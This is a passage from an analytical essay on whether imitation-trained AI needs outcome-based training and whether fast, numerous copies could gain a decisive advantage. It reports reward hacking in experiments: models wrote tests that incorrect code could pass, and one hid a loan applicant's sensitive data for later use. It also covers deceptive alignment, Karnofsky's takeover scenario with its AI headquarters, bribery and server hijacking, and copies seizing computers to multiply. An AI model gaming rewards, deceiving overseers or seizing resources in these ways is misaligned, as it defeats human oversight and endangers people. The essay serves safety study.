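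Byrnes mentions Ought's experiments in relay programming as loosely related evidence. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, then handed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The relays solved some of the puzzles, so useful work can pass through many people who each understand little of it. But experienced programmers already had the concepts these puzzles required, while the one-hour workers in Byrnes's example have to create them. The puzzles also came with a known way to divide them, whereas a person who has never heard of a matrix does not know which smaller questions would lead to linear algebra.

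MONA avoids outcome rewards by training a model on approval of each single step and ignoring what happens later. Besides the blocks and the camera, Farquhar and colleagues tested it on language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests that incorrect programs could pass. In another, a model had to leave an applicant's sensitive personal information out of a loan file before making a decision. Ordinary training led it to hide the information in the file for its own later use. MONA prevented both strategies because the first step was no longer rewarded for what happened in the second.

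The method probably can't find moves like AlphaGo's move 37, but it is better suited to scientific research. A supervisor can approve an experiment because it would distinguish between two theories, without knowing which theory is right, and the experiment may then reveal something neither the supervisor nor the agent expected. The supervisor could also use copies of the model to evaluate difficult proposals, as in iterated amplification. The method fails when an approach is so unfamiliar that the supervisor can't see its promise until it has worked.

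Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors made a third proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories to explain observations and another that uses the theories to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own in the world. Given data $D$, it would answer by averaging over theories $T$ according to how probable each is:

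$$P(\text{answer}\mid D)=\sum_T P(\text{answer}\mid T)\,P(T\mid D).$$

A theory is more probable if it is simple and predicts the data well. Suppose theory A starts with a probability of 80% and theory B with 20%, and a new observation had a 10% chance under A and an 80% chance under B. Multiplying each theory's starting probability by the chance it gave the observation yields 0.08 for A and 0.16 for B, so B now has a probability of two-thirds. The system has revised its probabilities using evidence, without being rewarded for any action.

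Bengio and his co-authors would also have the system suggest experiments, by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. An experiment can't help decide between two theories that predict the same result, but it settles the matter if they make opposite predictions with certainty. Choosing experiments this way does look ahead to one consequence, better knowledge. Without a limit on resources, the most informative experiment might be an enormous one that uses what people need for other things. The proposal therefore still depends on people, or some other safeguard, to limit which experiments anyone carries out. It is also mostly a research programme, and nobody has shown that a system can search the space of possible theories well enough to create a new science.

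### Selecting ideas and selecting actions

Byrnes's conclusion about danger requires both that open-ended discovery needs selection and that choosing ideas because they are true, proved or predictive creates the same pressures as choosing actions because they succeed. But these two kinds of selection can differ greatly in which other properties they allow the chosen ideas or actions to have.

| What the system keeps | What decides | What might also pass |
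|---|---|---|
| Theorems | A proof checker | False statements that exploit a fault in the checker |
| Theories | Agreement with measurements | Theories that fit accidents in the data |
| Research methods | The number of results they produce | Taking computers from other researchers |
| Actions in the world | Whether they achieve a goal | Any action that works, including deception |

A proof checker examines only the text of a proof. Owning more computers does not make an invalid proof valid, so filtering theorems with a checker does not directly reward gaining resources. The same is largely true of prediction, as long as the forecasts do not affect the events. If a system publicly forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training on such cases would reward forecasts that cause their own success. Developers could avoid this by training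 only on events that nobody could have changed in response to the forecast.

Byrnes gave a good answer to this distinction in the discussion of his February post. When a method of proof fails, a mathematician becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes regards this as reinforcement learning in the brain and as essential to succeeding at mathematics. Random guessing followed by a perfect filter would take far too long, so a system that discovers theorems also has to learn which attempts are worth making, which means selecting actions.

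But the behaviour that training reinforces still depends on which actions are available. If a system can only write lines of proof, training on success will reinforce writing better lines of proof and perhaps exploiting faults in the checker. If it can also rent computers, persuade colleagues or copy itself, and training gives credit to every earlier step that led to a theorem, training will reinforce those actions too. This gives training a clear way to instil a drive to gain resources, even though the system's official task is finding truths.

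The same difference applies to a collective whose individual models never change. One library might keep only proved theorems, while another keeps the working methods of whichever teams proved the most. If one team got ahead by taking idle machines from others, that habit would be kept in the second library, and new members would learn it there. This would not count as outcome-based training, because no model's parameters would have changed, but the collective would be under much the same pressure. Human institutions already have this problem, such as when a university rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish and gets more papers of lower quality.

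Under the strict definition, training a model on its own proved theorems is outcome-based. So if the models in the sealed box must update their parameters by training on their own ideas, selected by a checker, then open-ended discovery needs outcome-based training, though not necessarily the kind that rewards gaining power. A system like Scientist AI, which revises its theories to predict new measurements, would avoid outcome-based training if it could be made to work. Byrnes makes a strong case that discovery needs some form of outside correction, but a considerably weaker case that this correction has to create a ruthless agent.

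### Tests with text from before a discovery

Evidence that does not yet exist could change some minds on each side. Byrnes has named three results that could confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a system without pretraining, using only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the system was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model remained well-behaved after so much of this training that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might be confused if reinforcement learning produced answers that the base model would practically never have written, however cleverly anyone sampled it. To persuade some of their opponents, the defenders of imitation would have to show a model reaching an important idea that its training text did not contain, then building further ideas on it.

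One direct way to look for this is to train a model only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training one on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Byrnes's linear algebra test follows the same plan, and he wrote in March 2026 that nobody had run it.

Text is hard to date reliably because old books can have modern introductions and libraries record some dates wrongly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events to check whether later text has leaked into the training data. It measures how well the model predicts a description of each event, and also asks the model what happened and when. The predictions begin to get worse around the cutoff, as they should. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) uses later chronicles to test a model of Classical Chinese in a similar way. The model's knowledge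 fades gradually, starting before 1840, because most of its material on the period comes from court chronicles that end in 1820. A dated model may thus have less knowledge than an educated person of its supposed date, as well as some knowledge from after that date.

The shortage of old text is an even greater problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. It reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern model, but its writing was less coherent. A 15-trillion-token pretraining run uses about 570 times as much text. GPT-1914 can barely sustain an argument about photography, so if a model like it failed to discover relativity, we would learn almost nothing about what imitation can achieve.

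Two attempts from 2026 come closer to testing discovery. Michael Hla trained a model on pre-1900 text and described to it some of the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity. The model sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but Hla considered it too small for meaningful reasoning. He also chose the experiments knowing what physicists later concluded from them, and identifying the relevant experiments was a large part of the original problem.

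The other is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it example programs in Python, a language first released in 1991, and asked it to write more. It solved a few simple problems, mostly with one-line programs or slight changes to the examples. This is a modest version of Byrnes's test, since the model had to use concepts from a field absent from its training. Its weak performance fits his prediction, but performance improved with model size, so a much larger model might do considerably better.

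Researchers can get around the shortage of text by using modern models and discoveries made after their training ended. *MOOSE-Chem* (2025) used 51 chemistry papers from 2024 and a model whose training data ended in 2023. Given the background to a paper and a collection of other publications, the system often produced a hypothesis close to the real one. It had to pick out the publications that had inspired the real hypothesis, but they were already in the collection. *InquiTree* (2026) finds that agents do worse on research problems from papers published after their training data ended than on problems from earlier papers, and interprets this as a failure to go beyond what the models had seen. But the agents include outcome-trained models such as DeepSeek-R1, so the result is as much evidence against reward-trained systems as against imitators.

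A fairer experiment would start with one large base model, trained on modern text with a whole field and everything that depends on it removed. A self-contained field would be better than one like linear algebra, whose removal would cripple the model because physics, statistics and computing all rely on it. One copy would then work on the field's founding problems with its parameters frozen, a second would keep training to predict new measurements or worked examples, and a third would train on whether its own solutions passed a check. All three would need the same computing power and the same chance to take notes. If only the third copy rebuilt the field, that would be strong evidence that open-ended discovery needs selection by results. If the second also rebuilt it, prediction with continued access to the world would be enough, at least for fields that people have already invented.

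## Scenario analyses: would speed, number and breadth be decisive?

Suppose future experiments show that only inventing whole new fields requires outcome-based training. Developers could then build fast, numerous and widely informed systems without it, and those systems might determine humanity's future even if they never produced an idea beyond human reach. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to do this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder has enough technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. The holder could be a machine, a company or a government.

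Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everybody else has. A million machine engineers might be decisive if only one company had any, but they would matter much less if ten rivals had a million each. Even if such systems could overpower humanity, whether anything would make them try is a separate question.

### Winning with human-level ability

In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky sets motive aside by asking readers to imagine that people, for some odd reason, keep designing AIs that can research and plan like humans and that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that these AIs could defeat us, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Bostrom and others had argued that a vastly cleverer machine could do this, but Karnofsky relies on numbers instead. He imagines several hundred million AI copies, each no cleverer than a person, which would outnumber the US armed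 forces and reserves by more than 100 to 1.

That population would then grow. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Companies would meanwhile put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps operating robots and military drones. Karnofsky compares this stage to the time before a revolution, when most discontented people behave well until they see a chance of winning.

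Because people could switch off the AIs' servers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting it for them, or make a deal with a government. They might also exploit security holes in a company's servers and use the machines without the staff noticing. Once a headquarters had weapons and human allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

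This argument depends heavily on the size of the AI population. On the earlier estimate, 580,000 copies would together work as many hours as 2.4 million people. The AIs would then start with about as much labour as the US armed forces and reserves, not 100 times as much. Matching the hours of 300 million people would take seven more doublings. If chip production allowed one doubling a year, the AIs would have to avoid suspicion for seven years while rivals built up their own AI populations.

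Organising so much labour would also be hard. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new staff would have to invent jobs for them, arrange them in teams and stop them from undoing one another's work. A million drones watching a city are probably easier to manage than a thousand researchers. Turning research results into weapons or products also requires prototyping, testing and manufacturing, and the first developer might have only a year or two before others had similar systems.

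Other governments would also react. A state that expected a rival to gain millions of AI workers might see a threat to its existence and sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Fear of such attacks would push governments to move AI research into fortified sites with their own power supply and an isolated staff. That would make it harder for AIs to gather power quietly, but people would then have built something very close to the headquarters Karnofsky describes, a fortified data centre that outsiders can't inspect.

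These objections make his scenario slower and messier but don't refute it, because a much smaller force can also win. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The conquest then took decades and depended on many thousands of local allies. AIs without bodies would depend on allies even more at first, so how many people they could recruit might matter more than how many copies of them there were.

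Karnofsky also considers the hope that AIs controlled by different groups would keep one another in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if all the AIs had goals different from people's and worked together, because then only their combined strength relative to humans would matter. Copies of one model could coordinate unusually well, since each can predict what the others will do. But models from competing developers have less in common, and systems that imitate people would presumably pick up people's conflicting loyalties too. Imitation alone gives them no obvious reason to side with other AIs.

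### Turning intelligence into power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that intelligence converts quickly into power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with control remaining mainly with people and organisations. They argue that analysis should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes this reasoning in its reply.

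Bostrom supports the link between mental ability and power with the example of humans, who have only somewhat more mental abilities than other apes yet dominate the planet. In a reply included in Grace's summary of his sixth chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, which sometimes kill them, and show no sign of dominating either species.

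Human intelligence also changed little over the last 20,000 years, while human power grew enormously through writing and accumulated technique. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* therefore questions whether general intelligence explains the growth, since better ways of storing and sharing information might explain it instead. This weakens the case for quality and strengthens the case for breadth and number. A system that holds most recorded knowledge, and can pass all of it to each new copy, has an extreme form of the advantage that may have made humans powerful. But people can use the same records, and can use the system to search them, so the knowledge alone doesn't put the system far ahead of them.

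Bostrom lists six abilities that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. Speed and number would probably help most with hacking and making money, because much of that work happens on computers.

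Even a fortune made this way would last only as long as people recognised the AI as its owner. In the discussion of the chapter, one participant feared an AI that traded its way to trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets, or make buyers sign on paper in person, rather than tolerate such dominance. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on advanced AI treat human institutions as worthless things that the technology will dissolve. Property and legal authority exist because institutions uphold them. An AI that people no longer recognised as an owner could keep its wealth only by force or deception.

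Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, which may adopt AI faster than hospitals do. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can still ignore the answer, so the study is good evidence that people will quickly consult AI but weaker evidence that they will quickly give it control.

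The two sides also disagree about how fast an AI can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of testing could grow. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AIs might need far less experience than today's. This is possible, but it would require more efficient learning than that of present imitators, which need trillions of tokens of text. Predictions about systems that learn as efficiently as people therefore don't automatically apply to fast copies of today's imitators.

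Members of both camps wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk in November 2025. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agree that such systems would not be a normal technology if deployed within a decade. The AI Futures Project had already argued that minds no better than the brightest people would be a crisis if they ran many times faster and could be mass-produced. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that a laboratory could build such a system without a long feedback loop with the real world.

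Speed and number could well be decisive if each copy had all the abilities of a top human. That condition is hard to meet without outcome-based training. Base models have the breadth, but they are poor at keeping to an assignment, finishing long tasks without a mistake and building on concepts absent from their training. Running more copies at higher speed would increase how much they can do, but it would not correct these weaknesses. An imitator that also copied how people learn, as Wyeth thinks future ones might, would come much closer to meeting the condition.

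### Why a faithful imitator might not try

In a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a highly capable imitator would probably be safe, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity. Very few people would accept human extinction even if they had such control, so a system that seized control and let everyone die would fail to imitate humans in both respects. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, two of which seem especially hard to dismiss.

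Yudkowsky argues that because people reason from ends to means, a system that simulates people must contain this ability somewhere. The rational subroutine that has it might discover that controlling humanity is the best way to reach its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, so predicting it doesn't require a planner that would take over the world to guarantee a result.

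They add that a plan inside a computer has no effect until something carries it out. Suppose the subroutine works out how to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account. It stores the necessary keystrokes in memory but sends no emails and moves no money. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what a person would do.

This second reply is weaker once developers connect the imitator to an email account, because the system then carries out the actions it predicts and its plans affect the world. But the imitated person would have made the same plans, so safety depends on the claim that people don't plan for total control. A hidden plan that differed from the person's could also take effect only by changing the predictions, and training would penalise the resulting errors.

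The other argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, concerns deceptive alignment. Suppose training produces an inner agent with a goal of its own. The agent realises that training would change its parameters if it imitated poorly, so it imitates well until it is deployed and training can no longer correct it. Then it acts to gain control. Good behaviour during training would be no evidence against such an agent, because a deceptive agent would behave well during training too.

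Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learners. They also give much the same answer as they gave to Yudkowsky's objection about attention. An agent whose choices have only ever affected a calculation has no reason to believe that it lives in a lasting world. It must know a great deal about the earth to predict people, but it could know this without believing that its own choices change anything there.

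Their other reply is that the agent couldn't protect itself. Some part of the network has to calculate what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve the result every time, which takes no intelligence. Training would tend to replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They compare this to a network that has learned to recognise both the subjects of images and the artists in audio files. If training continues on images alone, the network gradually loses its ability to recognise artists, because nothing maintains it.

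Cohen and Hutter don't call this argument conclusive, since it depends on the network's design and shared parameters complicate it. Their argument about the agent's beliefs is also weaker for language models than for a simple imitator, because language models are trained on many descriptions of how developers train and deploy AI. An inner agent would not have to invent the idea that its outputs have later effects, but it would still have to apply the idea to itself and gain something from doing so during training. The replies therefore suggest that deceptive alignment in a pure imitator is unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

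### A million copies at once

Cohen and Hutter consider one imitator at a time and don't discuss fast copies or groups acting together. Their premise is much weaker for a group. No single person has ever controlled humanity, but no one has ever had a million copies of themselves working at 100 times human speed, so history doesn't show what such a person would do. Groups have also repeatedly conquered other groups while each member behaved like an ordinary person. An empire needs soldiers who follow orders and clerks who keep accounts, and both are easy to imitate.

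Rare behaviour is also likely to occur somewhere in a large enough population. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to take control of some computers if given a good opportunity. A single imitator would almost certainly not try, but among a million copies sampling at temperature 1, about 100 would. Near temperature 0, every copy would do whatever is most probable, so none would try, but if most people would take the opportunity, all million copies would too.

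A hundred thieves among a million copies do not amount to a takeover. The other 999,900 might report them or refuse to help, as most people would, so the group might be more like a country with some crime than an invading army. The danger grows if a copy's behaviour affects how many more copies are made of it. If the thieves used the computers they took to run more copies of themselves, and their number doubled every week while the rest stayed constant, half of the population would be thieves after a little over 13 weeks. Like the spread of bad habits through a shared library, this growth would not need outcome-based training.

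The copies' situation could also change whom they imitate. One of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter draw from a story by Gwern, is that a model might mistake its recent output for the start of a story about a superintelligence and continue that story until the superintelligence wins. They think a model would not normally make this mistake, because its training text comes from people on earth. But developers often tell a language model that it is an AI, and much of the human writing about AIs working together is fiction about rebellion.

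They also reply that a human author can't write a plan that would really take over the world, so neither can a model that imitates one. This is convincing for a plan that needs superhuman cleverness, but less so for fraud, sabotage or hacking, where people have written down methods that work. A million copies of a model acting out a story that uses such methods could do great damage without a plan for total control.

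### When people give the orders

An imitator doesn't need its own drive towards power if a person gives it the goal. Cohen and Hutter cite ChaosGPT, a chatbot-based agent that a user deliberately told to destroy humanity. The same objection about plans applies to it. But someone who already runs a company, an army or a government may have a workable plan and lack only enough people willing to carry it out.

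Rulers have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd and clerks who can leak a document or work slowly. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, not counting informers, to watch some 16 million people. At the same ratio of working hours to people watched, 580,000 AI copies running around the clock could watch more than 400 million. They couldn't arrest anyone, but they could read messages and write reports, and nobody would have to persuade them that the work was right. Breadth would help too, because a ruler whose systems understand law, finance and engineering would need to confide in fewer human experts.

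Training by imitation alone may even make this kind of misuse easier. A base model continues the text it receives, so a ruler can give it the beginning of a secret policeman's report and have it write the rest. Developers commonly teach models to refuse such requests by having people rate their answers, which counts as outcome-based training. They could instead teach refusal from written examples, which is still imitation, but anyone who controls the model's parameters could train it on different examples to remove the refusals.

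Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, they consider filters and browser warnings more effective against phishing (emails that trick people into revealing passwords) than restrictions on what a model may write. This approach is sensible against criminals but offers little protection against a government that controls the filters, or a company acting inside its own data centres. Their prediction that people and organisations will remain in control is therefore only partly reassuring, because in these cases the people in control are the ones misusing AI.

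The main protections would then be that other people have comparable systems and that the ruler still needs people to run power stations and carry weapons. Both could fail, for example if one government took over a leading developer and already had armed robots. Such a decisive strategic advantage would not require an inner agent or outcome-based training, and the machines could faithfully imitate obedient employees throughout.

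### Building the next system

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that all forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. His sixth chapter extends the idea to single skills. For example, an AI that was poor with people but very good at AI research might develop the social skills it lacked.

This matters for imitators because they can imitate AI research. Published papers explain how to write problems with checkable answers, reward a model's successes and repeat the process, and anyone who can follow them can train a system on outcomes. The imitators wouldn't need to discover a new principle, though making the result much better than existing systems might require one. They wouldn't need a drive to gain power either. Many AI researchers train reinforcement learners, so a system could train one while still imitating those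 researchers accurately, whereas it would have to stop imitating them to take over the world.

How long this would take depends on how much of AI research faster labour can speed up. Under the two estimates discussed earlier, infinitely fast labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 2.7, so ten years of research would still take about four or five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect real-world bottlenecks to stop self-improving AI from reaching superintelligence, while the AI Futures Project expects capability to rise rapidly once AI does the research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in Asterisk that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement. Both they and the AI Futures Project think such self-improvement would be dangerous, and perhaps catastrophic, if it happened in secret.

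| Form | Capacity to overpower humanity | Motive, without outcome-based training | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster planning and hacking, but factories, experiments and human decisions still take time | Speed adds none, though long runs may leave the situations people have recorded | Brings outcome-trained successors sooner |
| Number | Labour on the scale of an army or a state, if something coordinates it | Unlikely in one copy, but rare behaviour appears somewhere among a million | Runs many training experiments side by side |
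| Quality | The greatest, since people might not foresee its plans | Depends on how the quality arises | Could improve itself or design the other forms |
| Breadth | Small by itself, but reduces dependence on human experts | No known reason for one | Combines knowledge of chips, software and training |

The same imitators could work on safety. Both camps in Asterisk agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and they want more research on reading models' internal workings, monitoring their written reasoning and supervising systems that are hard to check. A million assistants might help a great deal. But if they make safety and capability research both five times faster, safety gains no ground on capability, and governments have a fifth of the time to respond. To gain ground, the developer would have to give safety a larger share of the labour. Capability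 research may also benefit more from the extra labour, because a benchmark score quickly shows whether an idea worked, while a safety method can look successful until a more capable system defeats it.

Developers could also tell the imitators not to build outcome-trained successors, and a good imitation of a conscientious employee would usually comply. Developers could withhold the large computing clusters that such training needs, which would work even if some copies disobeyed. If the first system proved both safe and useful, other developers might copy its design to avoid the work of inventing another. The AI Futures Project likewise considers such controls valuable while AI remains near human level, because they give people more time to find better solutions.

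None of these measures restrains a competitor. If outcome-based training makes systems more capable, a company that falls behind or a government that fears a rival's lead has a strong reason to add it, and its own researchers can do so without help from an imitator. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planning agents and treat imitators more lightly. For that to work, the rules for imitators would also have to cover what people build with them and apply to every developer with enough computing power to train a successor.
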